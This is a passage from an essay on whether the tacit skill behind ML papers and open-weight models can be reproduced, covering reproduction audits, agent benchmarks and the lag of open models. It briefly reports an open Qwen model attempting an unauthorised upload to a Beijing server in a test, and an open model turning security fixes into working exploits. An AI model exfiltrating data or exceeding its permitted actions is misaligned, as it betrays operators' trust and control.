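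Attempts to reproduce the same claim could also reach opposite conclusions. A commenter replying to ProCreations, who came second, counted 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical statement about a range of values that included its endpoint. One contestant tested the endpoint and found that the statement failed there. Another tested mainly values inside the range, saw a bad result near the edge and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both because it graded each logbook on the evidence it contained.

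In a smaller audit, SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, used agents to examine all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, less than 1% of submissions. An account in Chinese, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), reports that more than a third had no public code. SAI reproduced over 40% of a paper's claims for 34 of the papers, and over 80% for only 8.

机器之心 gives these figures out of 105 papers, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives them out of 92, the number of papers with at least five checkable claims. Either way, fewer than one in ten passed the 80% mark.

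Raff worked under different conditions, so comparing his 63.5% with this result doesn't show that papers have become much worse. He chose papers that interested him, many of them about algorithms that fit on a desktop computer, and could return to a difficult one for years. The agents worked on whatever papers the conference had accepted and had to finish within weeks. They did worse even though they often had the authors' code, which Raff did not use. Their results better indicate how much a hurried reader can get from a typical paper than what a determined specialist could do with it.

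### Four reasons a reproduction can fail

A failed reproduction supports the laser finding only if the person who failed lacked knowledge that the original team had. Many of the failures in these studies had other causes.

Raff's recollections give the clearest picture of missing knowledge, though he had not written down the reasons for his difficulties at the time. The usual ones were ambiguous notation, a step missing from the paper, equations whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and a "minor" setting that turned out to matter a great deal. An author could explain each of these in a sentence or a few lines of algebra. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false.

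People now often ask for such explanations publicly, on the code's repository page. Anyone who reads the answer later can use it, whereas when one of Collins's laser builders telephoned for help, the answer usually stayed with the caller. *ReproRepo* (2026) uses these public posts to test whether AI agents can spot the problems that users reported.

In other cases the reader knew what to do but lacked the materials. Four of the papers in SAI's audit depended on models that had since gone offline, so even a skilled researcher can no longer reproduce their results exactly. Another paper reported scores from a judge model, but the release included neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores. These cases support the advocates of released weights, because a later researcher could still run a model with downloadable weights.

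Missing materials and missing skill partly overlap, because a skilled team can replace some of what it wasn't given. Meta, for example, made up for GPT-3's missing training code much faster than EleutherAI did. Someone who can't rewrite a missing script may blame the release for a gap that a more experienced engineer would hardly notice.

A lack of computing power stops other attempts. SAI estimated that fully rerunning an ICML talk paper would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. Seventeen papers would have cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware, the median paper's score rose from about 29% to between 42% and 50%. Limited resources therefore explain a good part of the shortfall, though the typical paper still scored poorly on the remaining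 experiments.

Raff had access to a computing cluster but reproduced none of the ten papers that needed one. He suspected that either the software for such work was immature or authors had left out details of how their clusters were organised, but he could not tell which.

The last cause is that the published result was wrong, in which case a better engineer is more likely to fail to reproduce it. Abid reports that participants found a flawed theorem, code that trained a model with a different formula from the one in the paper's theory, and test scores distorted by the blank tokens that pad short texts to a standard length. Several authors confirmed the problems and began making corrections. SAI found a paper whose authors advertised training 0.77% of a model's weights, although they had trained 6.31% in the version they released.

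It can be hard to tell a wrong result from a clumsy reproduction. Reviewers later found that some of the supposed refutations in the ICML challenge were themselves wrong. This is a small-scale version of Collins's experimenters' regress, but it is less serious than it was for gravitational waves because people can read both programs and argue about a particular line. A mathematical claim that fails at one endpoint is also refuted no matter how many other values someone tests.

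None of these studies sorted all its failures by cause, so the proportion that came from missing knowledge is unknown. The overall failure rates are at best an upper limit on how often missing knowledge caused a failure.

### How far this applies to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small experiments. A desktop computer was enough for 213 of the 255 papers in Raff's study. Ai2 estimates that training and evaluating its first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost $2.75 million, about 300 times the median cost of rerunning an ICML talk paper. Someone who misreads a paper while reproducing a small experiment can try again the next day, but a team that discovers the same kind of mistake in the third week of a large training run may have to throw away most of its budget.

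But the standard for reproducing a paper is also stricter than the standard for rebuilding a model. Many papers claim that one method beats another by a certain amount, and a small difference in the settings can erase that advantage. Someone rebuilding a model only needs to make one that is about as good, in any way they can. Ai2 never reproduced DeepSeek's R1, but it got similar scores on several reasoning tests with its own recipe. So rivals can catch up quickly even when the rate of exact reproduction is low.

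People who write conference code also have different incentives from people who train large models. A student's program may need to work only until the deadline. Ai2 and Hugging Face expect to reuse much of their software for the next model, so they have a reason to maintain it. An audit of conference code probably makes releases like theirs look worse than they are, but it may make most open-weight releases look better than they are, since those seldom include adequate training code.

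Papers may also be a poor sample of what the leading laboratories know. 机器之心's article reports an OpenAI researcher's remark that people there no longer read papers, which was partly a complaint about exaggerated and fabricated results. The article adds that many important advances in large language models never appear in papers. A laboratory's engineers can learn from these unpublished results, but no reproduction study will examine them. According to the article, the same laboratories still use conference papers to decide whom to hire.

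The PPO case is probably the most relevant to language models, because developers use PPO and its relatives in post-training. A method with one short formula needed dozens of little-publicized details to work well, and a modern training recipe combines many such methods. Shared software can hide that complexity from its users. Raff reproduced 27 of 28 deep learning papers, and he suspected that libraries such as PyTorch, which handle much of the difficult programming, had made work on graphics chips easier. He had no comparable tools for work on clusters, which is closer to frontier training, and all ten of his attempts to reproduce it failed, though ten attempts by one person are weak evidence.

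## Whether AI agents can supply the missing skill

Raff thought better software libraries had replaced some of the skill he needed to reproduce a paper. AI agents might replace much more. A group that has downloaded a model but employs nobody who has trained one could give an agent the files and ask it to do the engineer's work. Collins, however, has argued for decades that machines can't fully take over human expertise, because some of it belongs to a community and a machine doesn't live in one.

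### Collins on machines and society

Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, argued that a brain produces human intelligence only when it works within a society. In one of his examples, a man who is 69 inches tall multiplies by 2.54 on a calculator and gets 175.26 centimetres, but tells people he is 175 centimetres tall. He corrects the calculator's answer without noticing, because he knows how precisely people talk about height. Collins calls this "repair". People also constantly repair each other's muddled speech, and Collins thought machines could not yet do this well for people.

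Collins divided AI into six levels and placed the machines of the time near the top of level II, where a machine is useful but people have to keep repairing its output. A level III machine would repair people's mistakes as well as they repair its own, and could absorb a culture as people do. He said a machine would prove him wrong if it passed a Turing test demanding enough to probe its grasp of social context. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a hidden machine from a person.

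Collins has softened his position. According to a review by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he argued in his 2018 book on AI that deep learning, the technique behind language models, was fundamentally incapable of human-level intelligence. But in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepted that language models undergo something "much closer to human socialisation" than earlier AI did, because they learn from people's language instead of following a programmer's rules. He thought they still lacked the equivalent of early childhood, when people learn to talk and to tell truth from lies. He wrote that they might acquire it once they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

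Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the argument to research. Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper criticising the design of the standard detectors. One of them admitted that it was professionally done, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the paper looked like a familiar kind of attack on relativity that physicists no longer took seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to each other in small, closed groups, which language models can't join.

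They see the same pattern in the TEA laser, whose builders copied the short electrical lead from one another before anyone explained it in writing. A language model could have learned the rule from that explanation, but by then physicists would have had new, unwritten tricks. On this account, an agent may know established practice thoroughly and still lag behind the people developing new techniques.

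Machine learning engineers discuss much of their work in bug reports, code comments and chat messages, which a machine can read. Collins and Thorne treat messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of speech, so a laboratory that gives an agent its internal messages gives it access to part of their conversation. They also concede that a model able to handle speech could in principle join a group of experts, as Collins did with the gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years. The model would still lack a physicist's general training, as he did.

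Collins and Thorne are less convincing on why language models improve. They attribute much of the improvement to changes in what people have written or to developers' manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the performance of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Latent Space reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems.

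Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, questions whether collective tacit knowledge exists. He argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, not that a group possesses knowledge as a whole. If Turner is right, a machine needs enough of the right interaction but doesn't need to be a member of a society. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Davies's definition requires, roughly, an internal structure that explains a whole pattern of behaviour. This is easier to meet than Collins's standard because it doesn't involve a community.

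*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that some knowledge is impossible to write down because of its structure, so better recording tools and faster computers won't help. Collins, by contrast, thinks science could in principle spell out bodily skills such as cycling. If the paper is right, an agent might have a skill stored in its weights that it couldn't turn into instructions, but it could still do the work for someone who lacked the skill.

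### Recovering what a paper leaves out

Much of what an outsider lacks may not be collective knowledge. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperRepro, an agent system designed to recover the details that authors leave out of their papers. The paper borrows the names of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge, but defines each by what an agent needs to work out a missing detail.

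Anyone who reimplements a paper has to make many decisions, such as how to prepare the data. Li and colleagues consider four sets of resources, each of which includes everything in the one before:

- R₀ is the paper itself.
- R₁ adds the papers it cites and their code.
- R₂ adds what happens when the agent runs its own program, including error messages, logs and scores.
- R₃ adds a wider group of similar papers, with their code and the results of running it.

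If R ⊢ d means that the agent can correctly settle decision d using resources R, and R ⊬ d means that it can't, then the tacit knowledge behind a paper is

K = {d : R₀ ⊬ d and R₃ ⊢ d}

A decision is tacit if the paper doesn't settle it but the full set of resources does. A tacit decision is relational if R₁ is enough to settle it, somatic if the agent also needs R₂, and collective if the agent needs R₃.

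Li and colleagues give the example of PGL, a recommendation method that uses a graph linking each item to the items most like it. Two related methods, FREEDOM and LATTICE, have public code for building such a graph. FREEDOM's code builds a fixed graph, while LATTICE's builds one that changes and would need adapting. PaperRepro gives each candidate a weight for relevance, plus a bonus of 0.15 if it can reuse the code unchanged:

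FREEDOM: 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60

LATTICE: 0.37 + 0 = 0.37

It therefore chooses the fixed graph, which PGL's official code uses. This is relational knowledge by Li and colleagues' definition, because the answer came from a related paper's code.

PaperRepro first has five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers that have public code. It keeps the few that rank highest, after penalizing those on which the reviewers disagree. It then sorts the parts of the program into those it can copy, adapt or must write itself. In the recommendation tasks, only 28% of the code in the first version of the program was new. PaperRepro then runs the program, compares the scores with those in the paper being reproduced, and repairs the program until the difference is small or it runs out of attempts.

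The last step draws on a list of common practices. To compile it, the system reproduced 191 other papers and looked for patterns that recurred in at least half of a group of similar papers. It kept a pattern only if it also improved results on a separate set of papers. The first round produced basic programming rules, and later rounds added training tricks and broader design advice.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers from 2025 or later, about recommendation, time series and graph learning. They measured the gap between each reproduction and the official code:

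gap = |official score − reproduced score| ÷ the larger of the two × 100%

If the official program scores 0.80 and the reproduction scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best earlier system using the same language model. Its gap was smallest on long-term forecasting, at about 3%, and largest on anomaly detection, at about 25%.

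They also removed one step at a time. The table shows the average gap that resulted.

| Version of PaperRepro | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without comparing components with related code | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without the list of common practices | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without selecting the most relevant papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Without running and repairing the program | 49.55% | 52.33% |

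These losses don't measure how much of each kind of knowledge a paper omits. For recommendation, they add up to about 109 percentage points, more than the largest possible gap, so the steps must partly depend on each other. Running the program matters most, but some of its benefit comes from ordinary debugging, since a program that crashes gets the worst possible score.

The repair step also aims for the paper's published score, which is close to what the test measures. A program could reach that score by a different method from the paper's. To check for this, Li and colleagues had three experts per task rate the code for faithfulness to the method, matching settings and completeness. PaperRepro averaged 8.49 out of 10, compared with 6.23 for the best earlier system.

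Collins would recognise the relational part, since authors leave out details they assume readers know, and an outsider can find those details in code that someone else has published. The somatic part has little to do with the body. A cyclist can know how to balance without being able to explain it, whereas PaperRepro uses trial and error to test whether its program works.

The collective part is the most doubtful. PaperRepro finds conventions that many programs share and turns them into a written list. People had already written these conventions into code, though nobody had gathered them in one place. Li and colleagues gave the list to other language models, and it improved those models' reproductions too, which shows that the conventions had become explicit knowledge. Collins's baker knows when a loaf may depart from the usual standard, and a list of what most bakers do isn't enough to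 determine that.

The definition also excludes any skill that agents can't acquire, because a decision belongs to K only if the agent can settle it from R₃. K also depends on the agent, since a better one could settle more from the paper alone. PaperRepro shows that agents can recover much of what papers omit when a field has plenty of related public code, but there may be no such code for a laboratory's unpublished training method.

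### From PaperBench to RECLAIM

In 2025 OpenAI introduced PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the authors' code. OpenAI and the papers' authors divided the work into 8,316 small tasks so that agents could get credit for partial success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. Machine learning PhD students and graduates scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work.

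Agents have improved a lot since then. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) introduces AiScientist, a system in which several specialised agents share files of plans, code and experimental results, so later agents can see what earlier ones tried and why it failed. Using the open-weight model GLM-5, AiScientist outscored OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5. The highest scores in the table come from a comparison by MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents.

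| Agent or model | PaperBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | OpenAI |
| GLM-5 with a simple agent | 22.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| GLM-5 with AiScientist | 33.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | MindStudio |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | MindStudio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | MindStudio |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | MindStudio |

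The jump from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 is probably too large to come from the models alone. Chen and colleagues gave each agent one chip and 24 hours per paper, and used GPT-5.4 to grade the results. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% on the full PaperBench and 43.4% on an easier version that grades the code without running it. Scores from different versions or graders aren't comparable, but the best models have nearly reached the top of the scale in at least one set-up.

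Rerunning released code is easier still. Princeton researchers built a test of this called CORE-Bench. They declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's coding agent than with the researchers' own agent, according to Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) was a harder test that required agents to reproduce one number from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The sample deliberately included papers whose authors had released little. The table shows the best agent's success rate in each group.

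| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The papers differ between groups, so the release alone may not explain the whole decline. Still, the contents of a release evidently matter even when agents are used. These results also understate what agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues tested four fairly modest models, three of them open-weight, and ran each only once per paper. The strongest overall was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

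Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time, so most did not fail for lack of chips. The most common error, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An experienced engineer would probably have checked, as Hugging Face's team did when it compared SmolLM3 with saved copies of its predecessor. But this habit is easy to put into words, so developers could tell agents to check or train them to do so.

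When they had code but no weights, two of the four agents achieved at least a partial result on about two-thirds of the papers, though neither fully reproduced more than 27%. A partial result could be valuable to someone who wants a useful model and doesn't need the last few points of a published score.

### Explaining experts to novices

Agents might also help people acquire an expert's skill. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. In one example, a tutor asks for 6 × 9 + 2 and the pupil answers 99. A novice might just say this is wrong, while an expert might suggest working out 6 × 9 first.

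Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and turned their explanations into three steps for deciding how to reply to a mistake. Cho and colleagues showed GPT-4o conversations containing pupils' mistakes, with replies from experts and novices, and asked it to work out the steps behind the experts' replies. They then divided people who had never taught mathematics into five groups. One group received GPT-4o's steps, another received the experts' own account, and a third received no guidance. The fourth received steps that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations, and the fifth received steps it had written under a rule that there had to be exactly three.

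After exclusions, 456 people remained, or about 90 in each group. Those who received steps drawn from experts' replies came closer to expert performance than those who received the experts' own explanation. The experts had evidently shown more in their replies than they had explained, as Polanyi would have expected.

GPT-4o wrote the guidance and also graded the novices' replies for usefulness, care and how human they sounded, so it might have favoured replies that followed its own advice. Cho and colleagues checked its ratings against those of experienced tutors, and found similar results with other language models. But according to their analysis, the model had mainly picked up how experts communicate, which matters more in tutoring than in fixing a training run.

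Machine learning engineers leave extensive records of their work. An agent could read thousands of changes to a training program, with the runs before and after each change, and infer when the team tended to trust a small experiment. It would need to see the failed attempts as well as the final code, because the final code alone would teach it little about the team's judgement.

### Doing research and judging it

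Agents already do some research well. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. As the title implies, people had already defined these problems and could measure them, so an agent could try an idea and see whether the score improved.

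A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* describes a similar success on work closer to what someone with released weights would do. Its system did all the post-training for a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's open model Nemotron without human researchers. A-EVO Lab calls the result narrow because it covers one task and one base model. The system also ran the process on versions with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but there was no human result at that scale for comparison.

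Choosing which ideas deserve a trial is harder. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals and compared the answers with experts' choices. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two of them did about as well as guessing, and one did worse.

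With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below half need not mean that a model has poor judgement. People also disagree about proposals, and the experts might have been wrong about some of them. Even so, these results show no sign that this kind of judgement improved along with the models' other abilities.

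AI systems also have trouble judging finished work. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one study in which AI reviewers gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. In another, changing the model that did the judging raised the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to human work from 14% to 82%. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly have agents run experiments but still decide for themselves which results to trust.

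Choosing a research direction seems similar to how Collins's physicists decide which papers to ignore, and it may be the part of research he is most nearly right about. But agents may just lack good feedback, rather than needing to live in a society. Testing whether a program is faster takes minutes, while finding out whether a research direction was good may take years. A laboratory that recorded thousands of its researchers' choices and their outcomes could use them as training data.

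### Who benefits most

Agents could reduce the advantage of the original teams. Qwen3.8-Max, which has the highest PaperBench score above, is an open-weight model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released it under a custom licence that is permissive except for large businesses. It also reports that only Kimi K3 and a handful of proprietary models did better in independent tests at launch. Anyone with enough chips can therefore run a capable agent themselves. The agent could find a wrong chat template, adapt a serving program to new hardware or run the small experiments needed to fine-tune a model.

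Public access to proprietary agents also helps. Latent Space's writers used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before its launch and called it a fully capable AI engineer. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki described it as the automated research intern he had wanted. Only months earlier, according to R&D World, the evaluation organisation METR had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not make fully automated AI research possible. Someone still needs to choose the project, but a small group using such agents could attempt work that once needed a team of engineers.

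Agents could also widen the gap, because a laboratory can use its newest model on its own research before anyone else has it. Governments may lengthen the wait. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable to the public at the time because of a US export-control directive. Both companies have since released stronger models publicly, so these restrictions only delayed access. But if agents speed up research enough, a head start of a few months could matter more than it used to.

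The original team also has records from which an agent could learn the team's judgement, including abandoned runs, arguments about whether to restart, and misleading small experiments. An outsider with the same agent usually sees only the finished weights and a report. Before agents, many of the records were of little use even to the laboratory because nobody had time to read them. If agents can extract an expert's reasoning from them, as GPT-4o did with the tutors, keeping them private becomes more valuable.

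Which effect matters more depends on what the outsider wants to do. Someone who wants to run or adapt a model only needs an agent good enough for the job, even if a laboratory has a better one. A group that wants to make a better model than its rivals also has to consider how good the rivals' agents are and how many chips each side can give its agents. Rebuilding an older model falls between these cases. It should get easier as agents improve, because the model stays the same, especially if its makers published their code and logs, as Ai2 and Marin did.

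## What holders of released weights keep if releases stop

An agent can work only with the files it has, and a developer can stop publishing them at any time. People who see open weights as a check on concentrated power often have this risk in mind. Kapoor and colleagues, quoted in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), argue that open weights are probably essential for limiting exposure to "a reversal in corporate strategy". If the makers of the leading open models all stopped publishing, or turned hostile to some of their users, the affected users would keep what they had already downloaded but would get no new versions, corrections or answers to their questions.

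### A supplier that held back

Alibaba did a mild version of this in November 2026. It had published the weights of its flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August, but launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, only as a paid service. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), the company promised to make smaller versions available soon.

People who had downloaded Qwen3.8-Max kept it but missed the improvements in its successor. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the new model's launch, reports that Alibaba redesigned three parts of the architecture. The new model uses 71 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token, while the old one uses 95 billion and so needs about a third more arithmetic. On Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, partly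 because Alibaba also cut its prices. Rivals can tell from the announcement which parts to work on, but they would have to find the new designs themselves.

Alibaba's decision not to release the weights of Qwen4-Max did little harm because Moonshot was still releasing weights, and had published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days earlier. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, against 48.5 for Qwen4-Max.

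Companies have moved both towards and away from open weights. Alibaba returned to its earlier practice of publishing weights with Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its Max series to have them released. Epoch AI notes that Meta moved away from open models after Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of them in 2024, while Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1. *Open weights are quietly closing up* warns that without competition from open models, a handful of companies could keep much of the value that users now get cheaply. That would require all the remaining suppliers to stop releasing weights, perhaps because of a new law or a chip shortage.

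### What survives at each level

Of the things holders can do with released weights, running a model would be least affected if releases stopped. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss on classified systems cut off from the internet, without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. The free serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, also come from people other than the model makers. A host of Moonshot's models would lose the company's help with faults and the live service that Moonshot uses as a standard for comparison. The host could prepare by saving a large set of that service's answers beforehand.

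A hostile maker can't switch off a downloaded copy, but the copy may already have unwanted tendencies. Stan reports that, according to the AI company Cohere, a smaller open Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. The report doesn't establish why. An operator can block such an upload by cutting the network connection. Removing the tendency takes more skill, because the operator must retrain the model and check that the retraining worked.

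Holders could also still adapt the weights, because specialists outside the original teams already do this and sell it as a service. A model would probably need more adaptation as it aged. A search tool can supply recent news, but a model that has never seen a new programming language may need further training to use it well. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A large hosting company could collect such feedback too, but it would need people who can run reinforcement learning reliably.

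Weights help less with rebuilding a model. They provide a standard to aim at and a teacher for distillation, but they don't show how the model was trained. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that add training data and code, and lists Ai2, Hugging Face and Marin among the groups that publish them. These groups have their own experience of training models, so they could still do it if Moonshot or Alibaba stopped publishing.

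Ai2's engineers have worked on smaller models, however. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as many. A rich sponsor could pay for the extra computation, but these figures don't show whether Ai2's engineers could handle the larger run.

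Released weights help least with building a better model. In 2016 some people objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a model could compete at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* contrasts this with the present, when people can use an open model "but not improve upon it". That is too strong if it includes fine-tuning, but roughly right about making a model that beats the latest closed ones, which takes chips, data and people who have trained large models before. A team that had all three could save money by continuing training from released weights, but it would inherit the original design.

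### How quickly a frozen model falls behind

If other companies keep training, a model that nobody updates falls behind newer ones even though its files never change. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open and closed models using Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark scores. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score, then counted the days from that date to the release of the open model's weights.

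Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. It was still the best open model, scoring 337 compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The 29 extra days are simply the time that had passed. Measured this way, a frozen model's lag grows by one day every day, even if nobody releases anything better. Raschka also counts only public models, and laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

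Other measures mostly put open models further behind. One of Epoch AI's estimates in *Open-weight models* is a lag of about seven months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the leading open model scores as well on cybersecurity as closed models did more than half a year earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a bigger gap on those with private questions.

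| What was measured | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
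| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Developers can tune a model for public tests more easily than for private ones, so the shorter lags may understate how far behind open models are. If so, people left with a frozen model would start further behind than the headline figures suggest.

The gpt-oss models show how an unchanged model falls behind. The larger one scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, when OpenAI released it in August 2025. GPT-5 came out two days later and scored 150.0, about 9 points higher. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, which widened the gap to about 17 points. Kimi K2.6, the newest open model that month, was fewer than 7 points behind GPT-5.5. Each score has a wide margin of error, so these gaps are rough, but open-weight users stayed close to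 the frontier mostly because new open models kept coming out.

Mozilla provides figures for a projection. It estimates that the length of task closed models can handle, measured by how long the task would take a person, doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models follow 4.4 months behind. If open releases stopped and closed models kept up that pace, then after t months closed models could handle tasks longer than the frozen model's by a factor of

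2^((4.4 + t) ÷ 5.5)

The factor is 1.7 at the start, nearly 8 after one year and about 36 after two. This extrapolation assumes a few years of steady doubling, which is a strong assumption, and treats the last open model as exactly average.

The frozen model would still do everything it could do before. Mozilla says that open and closed models both manage tasks of under eight hours, and a company that needs only such tasks could use the same weights for years. Interconnects expects open models to do more and more repetitive work, where a better model may add little. Security is different because the opponent's tools improve. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model from August 2026, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. Anyone could still use the model this way, but someone defending a network with it would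 increasingly face attackers who had better models.

### Whether the files spread power

Many companies support the argument that open weights spread power. In July 2026 a large group of them signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that open weights let organisations control their data, adapt models and avoid lock-in to one provider. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) goes further and says that open weights spread the ability to develop and govern AI as well as benefit from it.

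Some of the signatories would gain commercially. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* notes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models but none is strong enough to design its own chips. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some independent support for it. In one online marketplace, the balance between open and closed models shifted with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that the two compete. If releases stopped, existing open models could keep closed companies' prices down only for the work they still did well.

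Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) take the opposing view in a Nature article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend models, but after examining data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, they conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI. Large companies control most of what it takes to build a model and can influence even the free tools that others use. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) similarly argues that limited access to computing power keeps influence in few hands even when models are open.

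The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of control. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines has more control than one that rents access, and Widder and colleagues could accept this. But the hospital still can't decide what the next model will be like. The corporate letter partly concedes this by asking the government to expand access to computing and to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluations.

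It doesn't ask for measures to increase the number of people who can train models. Its signatories seem to assume that enough of these people already exist outside the leading laboratories, or that people will learn to train models by working with open ones. The first assumption is plausible for running and adapting models, because many outside companies do both. The second is doubtful for pretraining, because fine-tuning gives people little practice at it.

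Widder and colleagues count engineering as labour, along with work such as labelling data. In an earlier paper they noted that people who build a model from scratch make important "editorial" decisions, which comes close to the judgement described in Hugging Face's playbook. But their argument doesn't depend on that judgement being tacit, because a group without chips or data would be unable to compete even if every engineer's skill were written down.

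Skill matters to the dispute only if someone supplies the compute and data. A government might give a university a large cluster and a good dataset. If skill is scarce, the university could waste much of the money before it produced a competitive model. If experienced people are easy to hire, it might catch up in a year or two. Interconnects is closer to the second view, calling the long-term future of open models "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". Marin's small team gives that view some support, though it had earlier practice and outside advice. Nobody has yet tested this with inexperienced people at the scale of the largest models.

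### Could the skill of training lapse?

So far the closed companies have kept training new models. If everyone stopped, for example under an international agreement, no rival would pull ahead, but people might gradually forget how to train frontier models. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in this way.

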